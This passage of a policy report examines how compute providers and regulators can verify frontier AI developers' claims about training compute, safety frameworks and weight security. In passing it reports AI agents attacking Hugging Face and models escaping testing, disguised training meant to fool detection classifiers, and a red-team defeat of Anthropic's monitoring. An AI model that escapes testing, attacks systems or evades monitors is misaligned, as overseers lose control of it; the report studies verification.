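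These incidents also raised doubts about how far the Act applies before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The Commission's authority over promises made before training is probably at least as uncertain as its authority over a finished model under test.

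By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their security and risk assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Even a regulator that can impose large fines therefore has the same difficulty verifying developers' claims as a compute provider does.

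### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish safety disclosures and risk assessments and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). A company qualifies as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

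These large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, their capability thresholds, their use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased weights. They also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These rules don't require a filing before each training run, and the detailed report on a new model is due only when the developer releases it. But a large developer that has already trained one frontier model should have a framework in force when it starts the next, so a provider can ask for the current version and expect it to exist already.

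New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closely into line with California's law, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The act applies from January 1, 2027. It adds an oversight office, and large developers must file a statement with that office that includes who owns them. That filing would give a provider an independent check on a developer's answers about ownership.

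SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, made Illinois the only American jurisdiction at the time to require an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Audits strengthen a developer's statements about its current practices more than its forecasts, because an auditor can establish whether the developer follows its written procedures now but not whether those procedures will be enough for a model that does not yet exist.

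CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks, and points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy could override some state laws or lead to challenges to them. A provider that wants its attestation to survive such a change should write the full requirement into the contract rather than refer only to "compliance with SB 53".

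### The White House accord and Congress

The federal government has replaced compulsory reporting with a voluntary pact. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The pact creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

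In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing an engagement letter. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes one aim of the controls, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

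Since the accord covers training, a provider could reasonably ask a signatory, before a new run starts, whether the monitoring controls are running and whether the auditor has tested them. Both answers would describe present facts, but the accord itself does not require a company to give them to anyone before training.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they complied with the programme. The department could demand code, training data and weights. The bill would mostly bind developers after training, since the ban on release would not stop them from completing a training run.

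### Belfield's eight items

Belfield's proposal covers what a developer could disclose before training more completely than any of these laws. It starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks "before and during training" and to be open about how they did so. The companies exempted information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but said they would still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield asks what these commitments should mean in practice and proposes eight items to disclose, which the table lists with their types added.

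| Item | Type | Objection | Belfield's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Forecast | Rivals could plan their releases around them | Evaluators and public services could prepare |
| Compute, in FLOP | Forecast | It reveals costs and likely performance | It shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold |
| Pretraining data, such as biological sequences | Present fact | It reveals valuable sources and may help copyright plaintiffs | It helps outsiders judge specific dangers |
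| Capability, and whether it will approach a risk threshold | Forecast | It reveals likely performance | Others can compare it with the dates, data and compute |
| Plan for monitoring during training | Promise | It may expose weaknesses | The developer can limit the detail |
| Cluster's location, owner, energy source and size | Present fact | It may attract attacks and reveal costs | Large sites are visible anyway, and governments can receive the rest privately |
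| Security measures | Present fact | They may show attackers where to look | The public needs to know only that they meet the commitments |
| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Present fact and promise | Evaluators may become targets | There are few of them, and developers name them later anyway |

Belfield argues that the paperwork would add little burden because a frontier run is long, expensive and heavily planned, so companies already hold the information. This is convincing for dates, chips and contracts with evaluators, since a run could hardly go ahead without them. It is less convincing for capability, where Belfield argues that companies *should* have predictions if they are keeping their other commitments.

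Belfield takes the need for secrecy more seriously. Where publication would increase risk, he proposes publishing a summary and giving the details to a government. For example, a company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell the government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. On commercial secrets, he mostly asks the parties to weigh drawbacks against benefits, without suggesting how much weight to give either.

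Belfield also argues that sharing information with the public or a government should not raise competition concerns, but that private exchanges between rivals might. A compute provider that sells its own models competes with the developer, so passing sensitive information through a third party or a government, as Belfield suggests, is better in that case than disclosing it directly to the provider.

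Belfield's most useful idea for verification is to compare the declared items with each other. Scaling laws imply a rough relationship between a run's length, compute, dataset size and resulting capability. If a developer declares 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but only enough chips and days for 10²⁶, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a developer that wants to mislead can calculate consistent numbers. The comparison is much stronger when the provider knows one of the numbers from its own records. He accepts that surprises happen during training, so he wants a monitoring plan as well as a prediction.

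Several items become easier to check after release, when a reader can compare the evaluators named in advance with those in the system card, and the number of weeks promised to them with the number they received. Belfield regards this comparison as a main benefit of early disclosure. It would also favour developers that make precise statements over those that make vague ones, provided that somebody carries it out.

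### When a statement turns out to be false

The legal texts differ greatly in the price they put on a false statement.

| Text | What the developer states | When | To whom | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal (never final) | Current and planned runs, security, test results | Every quarter | Commerce Department | A crime if knowing and wilful |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol and protections | Before initial training | Attorney general, and the public in part | Civil penalties |
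| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The model will cross the threshold | Within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework, trigger points, tier forecasts | Within four weeks of the notice | AI Office | No separate fine, but the Act's duties still apply |
| California SB 53 | Framework, then a report on each model | In force continuously, and at release | The public and the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
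| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | From January 1, 2027 | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Roadmap for controls | By December 31, 2026 | The public | No legal penalty |

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, so in California the embarrassment of a public case may deter developers more than the fine.

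SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects an honest forecast that proves wrong. It is stricter about promises, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework even if it never lied about it. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's amended law follows the same approach.

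The California ban extends beyond official filings, so it appears to cover what a developer tells its compute provider about catastrophic risk. But only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so a provider that wants its own remedy needs a contract, where the type of statement matters a great deal.

If a developer warrants that every account with access to the weights needs a hardware key, one account without a key is a breach, even if the developer honestly believed there were none. If it promises 20 days of outside testing and allows ten, it has broken the contract, but it has committed fraud only if it never intended to allow the 20. It is harder to bring a legal claim over a forecast. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about what companies tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns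 out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. By analogy, a developer that predicts its model will stay below a threshold, and omits that results from its own trial models suggested it would cross it, is in a worse legal position than one that was only mistaken. A claim of "industry-leading security" is probably too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact.

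Even a clear breach may bring the provider little money. Contract damages normally compensate the provider for its own loss, and if the developer skips a safety test, most of the risk falls on other people. The parties can fix a sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that works as a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of loss, so they might reject a $50 million charge for a missed test. A right to suspend the developer's computing until the test takes place may be more practical, at least while the developer still needs the chips.

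All these remedies depend on showing that the statement was false. This should be easiest for declared compute, since the provider has its own records of chip use.

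## Measuring whether declared compute matches the run

A compute estimate has four inputs. The provider knows from its own records how many chips the developer used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. The fourth input is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in training, which the developer usually knows better than the provider. Most of the difficulty in checking a declared figure comes from utilisation and from deciding which work counts as training.

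### Estimating the total

The hardware method multiplies these four inputs. For the earlier example of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 90-day run comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation, 3.1 × 10²⁶ at 40% and 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50%. All three totals exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶, so uncertainty about utilisation makes no legal difference for a run of this size. It would matter for the same run on 35,000 chips, which would total about 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation, below California's threshold, and 1.4 × 10²⁶ at 50%, above it.

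Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. When Meta trained Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but these failures lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. Erben and colleagues think a developer can estimate total compute with high confidence in the last two weeks before pretraining, once it has finished its trial runs and committed the chips.

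A chip's peak speed is roughly twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act count both kinds of operation equally. Published estimates of peak speed also differ. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak that the Commission uses for the same chip, 989 trillion operations per second, the run would need about 38,000. A declaration therefore needs to give the chip model, number format and assumed peak as well as the total number of operations.

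The second method starts from the model instead of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD floating-point operations (FLOP), where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, predicting the next one takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward P.

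A developer that declares both estimates lets the provider compare them, but parameter counts and dataset sizes are often trade secrets, so an auditor may have to make the comparison. The comparison is also rough. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by a factor of two when some inputs are guesses, and they suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. The Commission is stricter and expects an estimate to be accurate to within 30%. For a declaration of 3.1 × 10²⁶, that allows 2.2 to 4.0 × 10²⁶, which is slightly wider than the range produced by 30% to 50% utilisation. A developer that has done its trial runs should be able to stay within the Commission's range.

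### What the provider's records show

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed staff at six commercial providers to find out what they already record.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Every provider has it for billing, and customers can hardly alter it |
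| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are busy and working together | Providers collect it for maintenance |
| Activity inside each chip | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Some providers collect it |
| Code, data and training settings | What the customer was actually doing | Providers do not normally see it |

The example run takes 216 million chip-hours. At 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches, that would produce 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20% to 60%, it would produce 1.6 to 4.7 × 10²⁶. From the bill alone, the provider could reject a declaration of 10²⁷ as impossible and question one of 10²⁶, which implies a utilisation of only 13%. But it could not tell whether 2.5 or 3.5 × 10²⁶ was closer to the truth. The chips may also have spent some of the time testing models or serving users, so the customer's total is only an upper bound for the run.

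Measurements from inside the chips narrow the range, but they are easy to misread. The standard "GPU utilisation" reading is the share of time a chip is doing any work at all. It can be close to 100% while the chip performs arithmetic at 40% of its peak, so a provider that put this reading into the formula would get more than twice the true total. Counters on the chip's matrix-multiplication units are a better guide. Power use is a cross-check, but it does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic.

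After the run, the provider can compare each input with its declared value. If the example run lasts 97 days instead of 90 and reaches 43% utilisation instead of 40%, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁶, about 16% above the declaration. The extra week explains about half of the difference, which the provider can confirm from the bill. Higher utilisation explains the other half, but to confirm that, the provider needs either the developer's logs or its own chip measurements. If the developer had declared only the total, the provider could not separate the two effects.

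### Telling training from other work

A large pretraining run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world. Inference, which means running a finished model, usually needs smaller groups of chips, and its load varies with demand. The work on each chip also differs, because only training calculates and applies changes to the model's parameters.

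Researchers have tested whether software can recognise these differences. Heim and colleagues describe earlier work on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, in which classifiers identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they recorded nine readings the chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use. None of these exposes code or data. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, usually from 30 seconds of readings. It missed 1.1% of the training samples and wrongly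 flagged 3.1% of the others. Accuracy was above 99% when they tested it on a type of chip left out of its training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe clamped around a single chip's power cable, so they did not have to trust any software on the machine. They distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy across 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. Detection was less reliable for some training that the researchers had disguised, but it improved when they retrained the classifiers on disguised examples.

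A false-alarm rate of 3.1% can be a problem when training is rare. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training, a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 others, so most alarms would be false. This matters less for a frontier run, because very few customers rent 100,000 chips and a 90-day run provides about 260,000 half-minute samples.

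Scale is a bigger gap in the evidence. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and neither experiment measured how much compute a job consumed. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because traffic between chips provides extra clues. Rahman and Tajdari did find disguised training easier to detect on several chips than on one, but nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier-size cluster.

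### Checks beyond the provider's own records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, it describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. The table applies these layers to a declared compute figure.

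| Layer | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a trustworthy log of their work | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Inspectors compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun samples of the work and check that everything declared adds up to the measured total | They need a separate cluster that both sides trust |
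| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report a false figure safely | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers may expose a false figure | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Outsiders cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the three technical layers until there is much more research and testing. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A commercial provider has no intelligence agency, but it could ask for interviews and whistleblower protection in its contract.

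The provider could also use a simple version of the adding-up test. If the developer attributes 180 million of its 216 million chip-hours to pretraining and 20 million to testing, the provider can ask how the other 16 million were used. This would make an omission harder to overlook, though it would not prove that the developer had described the 200 million correctly.

### What the figure leaves out

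An honest declaration can differ from the provider's meter because the two count different things. Under *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, developers leave out model versions they later discard. If a developer abandons a month of work on the example cluster and starts again, the meter shows about 10²⁶ FLOP more than the declaration. Counting rules also differ for merged models. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10²⁵, while the Commission's guidelines appear to require the sum, 10²⁶. The parties need to settle such rules before the run, or the developer can choose the more convenient one afterwards.

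A provider that hosts 40% of the example run can confirm only its own share, about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This may be common for a company with many compute providers, such as Anthropic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that if a developer divided a run to avoid oversight, detection would be difficult unless providers shared information. If a declaration broke the total down by provider, each one could confirm its own part, and an auditor could add them up.

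In both reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, a model generates many answers and the developer trains on some or all of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains the same model on the best ten, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including the 90 discarded answers. A figure that covered only the training step would leave out more than three quarters of the total.

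Generation also looks like inference to a classifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they grow more alike. There is little public information on how much compute frontier developers use for this stage. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, among the leading makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its methods or how it divided its compute. A provider would have to ask for a separate figure for each stage.

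In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher took 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the smaller model took 10²⁵, the smaller model used about 3% as much compute, but the gap in ability may be much smaller. Adding the teacher's compute is often impossible. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers built with 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their training compute. A developer can more easily state which other models' outputs are in its training data, since that is mostly settled when the run begins.

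Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which Erben and colleagues cite, estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026, which is below even the EU threshold. The estimate is very uncertain. The range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from 7 to 190 over that period, and the pace may have changed since 2023. But even the slowest of these rates would make comparisons of compute across several years misleading.

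### Compute as a legal trigger and as a measure of danger

Lawmakers chose compute thresholds for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, that developers can estimate it before a model exists, and that companies running the data centres may be able to verify it. A threshold also spares small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, that they do so once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost little compared with the run.

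Before training, compute is a better measure than the main alternatives. Benchmarks can't be run until there is a model to test, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on them. Cost in dollars follows compute closely, but prices change, and it is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

Objections to compute mostly concern what it fails to predict. Erben and colleagues discuss a 2024 critique by Sara Hooker, who argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold has a clear scientific basis. *The California Report* adds that image, language and other models use very different amounts of compute, and that compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. It concludes that governments should not use compute thresholds alone. Models can also improve after training if they spend longer on each answer,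 so *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that rules based only on training compute may underestimate their effects.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They would use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and would adjust it as algorithms improve. For dangerous smaller models, they rely on the Commission's separate power under the AI Act to designate a model on other grounds. They sensibly defend the threshold as a trigger, but they give up the idea that a fixed number of operations corresponds to a fixed level of danger.

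*The Closing Window* (2026) says that governments could use a compute threshold to restrain advanced AI only if training such models requires large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The second condition is harder to defend, given distillation and efficiency gains. A threshold that only triggers further questions can rest on much weaker assumptions, because flagging a harmless model just creates some extra paperwork. A provider can reasonably ask about security, evaluations and expected capabilities when a developer declares a large run, but a small declared run does not make those questions unnecessary.

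## Audits and incident reports on security claims

An inspector with enough access can check most security claims on the day the training run begins. Establishing whether the controls are good enough is harder, because that depends on who tries to get past them.

### Security levels by attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a system at each level should be able to stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which attackers could use each one.

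| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins with a second factor, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
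| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations, of which they can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the controls of all the levels below it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. An industry task force now wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion.

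RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND calls its lists of controls "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a developer that claims SL3 should specify which controls it has. Strong controls in one area don't make up for a gap in another, because a thief who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can bypass the other controls.

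Before training, the new model has no weights worth stealing, but a thief could take the weights of earlier models, the training code or the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five security levels to know-how. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to get it. An attestation that covers only weights therefore omits much of what a thief could take before training.

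### What security audits examine

Companies usually support their security claims with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm checks a company's description of its controls against evidence, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor tests samples and lists any exceptions.

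ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. A company decides which parts of its business to certify, assesses the risks, chooses controls and justifies leaving out any control on the standard's list. A certification body then checks that the company follows this process. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits at least once a year.

The scope of an audit matters most, because a valid certificate might cover a developer's customer service but not its training cluster. SOC 2 reports can also leave out the controls of suppliers such as cloud companies, in which case the reader needs the suppliers' own reports.

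Audits can also miss violations because auditors check only a sample of cases. Suppose a developer granted access to sensitive systems 3,000 times in a year and broke its approval rule in 30 of those cases. An auditor who checks 25 at random has only about a 22% chance of finding a violation. Audits also cover a fixed period, so a Type 2 report for the year ending September 30 doesn't cover a training run that begins in January. Companies often cover the months in between with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor doesn't check the letter.

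Neither audit requires a serious attempt to steal the weights, so a clean SOC 2 report is weak evidence that a company could stop a crime syndicate. RAND's SL3 does call for something close to such an attempt, by a well-funded outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes an attempt to "broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the related AI management standard ISO 42001. A company could truthfully write this without holding a certificate, so a provider should ask for the audit report and read its scope, dates and exceptions. Signatories of the White House accord are due to hire auditors by December 31, but this would help only if the companies include code and weight security in the audits.

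### What the provider controls and what the developer controls

Heim and colleagues call the provider a "securer", but the provider secures only part of the system. It runs the buildings, the hardware and usually the virtualisation layer, the software that divides physical machines among customers and keeps their workloads separate. The developer decides who may log in, what code runs and where copies of the weights go.

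| Protection | Who controls it | What the provider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Provider | Knows already |
| Chips, servers and network | Provider | Knows already, apart from hidden flaws in the equipment |
| Virtualisation layer | Provider | Knows already, unless the customer rents whole machines and runs its own |
| Accounts | Developer | Could inspect those on its own cloud, but must rely on the developer for the rest |
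| Training code | Developer | Must rely on the developer or an auditor |
| Staff vetting | Developer | Could inspect the written procedure, but must rely on the developer for the results |
| Weight storage | Both | Knows how it stores the customer's files, but must rely on the developer about copies elsewhere |

The provider would normally need permission in the contract to inspect anything, but it can test the developer's claim against what it already knows. The SL5 draft, for example, requires shielded equipment, controlled entrances and a separate protected area for weights within a single building. If a developer claimed SL5 for a run in an ordinary data centre, the provider would know at once that the claim was false.

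One of Anthropic's ten listed controls is a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. As an illustration, two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which gives the security team far more time to notice. A provider could check such a cap on its own network, but not whether employees' laptops run only approved software, which is another of the ten controls.

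Staff vetting is particularly hard to check, because the developer may be relying on someone else's assurance. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people employed by outside vendors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Only the vendors had vetted them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report. A provider that asks about vetting should ask about contractors separately.

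### What a chip can prove about itself

Hardware attestation replaces part of this trust with cryptography. The details vary between chips, but the usual procedure is:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. As the machine starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of each important piece of software before running it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
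3. The person checking the machine sends it a new random number, so that it can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with its secret key.
5. The checker verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the checker releases the key that unlocks the data or weights.

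Confidential computing combines this with a protected area of memory. Data stay encrypted until they are inside it, and the machine's operator can't read them there. The usual aim is to protect the customer from the provider, so the developer, as the customer, checks the provider's machines.

A provider or auditor could use the same procedure to check that a developer is running an agreed program, such as one that keeps a log of training. But a fingerprint shows only that the program is the same one as before. Someone still has to read the code to find out what it does, and approved software can have flaws.

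RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as the next important step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on a separate processor in the host machine. Manufacturers' security promises also exclude physical attacks, which a data centre's own staff are best placed to carry out.

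Hardware attestation can support a claim about the software on a particular cluster, but not a general claim that the company is secure. Even if every chip in the cluster passed, the developer could still have a copy of an earlier model on an unprotected server, or an unvetted engineer.

### What developers claim about themselves

Belfield notes that companies have occasionally stated their RAND security level in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended protections roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4 for different capability thresholds, but a recommendation doesn't establish which level a company has reached.

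Anthropic has published more detail. It adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The February 2026 report describes ASL-3 as strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to systems that process weights.

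ASL-3 is a weaker commitment than RAND's similarly named SL3, which should stop disgruntled employees. Anthropic recommends that the industry aim higher, at RAND's SL4, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report states that neither the company nor any other frontier developer can yet stop the strongest state attackers. Anthropic's admission about itself is fairly convincing, since it has little reason to invent a weakness, but it is much less able to judge its rivals' security.

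The most detailed outside challenge, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), argues that weights are at most as secure as the data centres that hold them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and its models run in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Habryka argues that if an executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, its staff could reach the machines and probably extract the weights. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would think an attempt on a competitor worth the risk within a year.

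Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that ASL-3 protections cover every cloud the company uses. His colleague Holden Karnofsky answered that the scenario was outside the policy, because people at a cloud provider who have access to the machines count as insiders. Habryka thought few readers would understand "insider" that way, and estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the policy instead of the 50 to 100 he had assumed. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorised access to the weights. Habryka responded that the policy's wording covered access to the machines, which is much broader than access to the weights.

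Neither side published evidence about the actual controls, so the exchange doesn't settle whether the weights were safe. It exposed an ambiguity that the definition in the February 2026 report doesn't resolve. An attestation could avoid this problem by naming the companies and jobs it excludes. The provider would also have to make its own statement, since only it can account for its staff.

Independent tests have been narrower. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is better evidence than a document review, but the test covered monitoring, and an attacker might have other ways to steal weights. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of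 its directors, request an outside review of the risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust had not requested one.

### Breaches since 2025

The known incidents mostly involve code, login keys and customer records. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to get into OpenAI's GitHub repository and reached private code (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) describes this as security testing. An audit before training could have covered the repository, but a review of its access rules might easily have missed a weakness that Hacktron found by trying to get in.

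The French developer Mistral had a code leak in May 2026. When someone offered its code for sale in September, the company denied a new breach, and the code closely resembled the earlier leak, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). A developer in that position could truthfully attest that it had suffered no breach since its last audit, even while others were still selling its code. A provider should therefore also ask what thieves have already taken and whether the developer has replaced any exposed passwords or keys.

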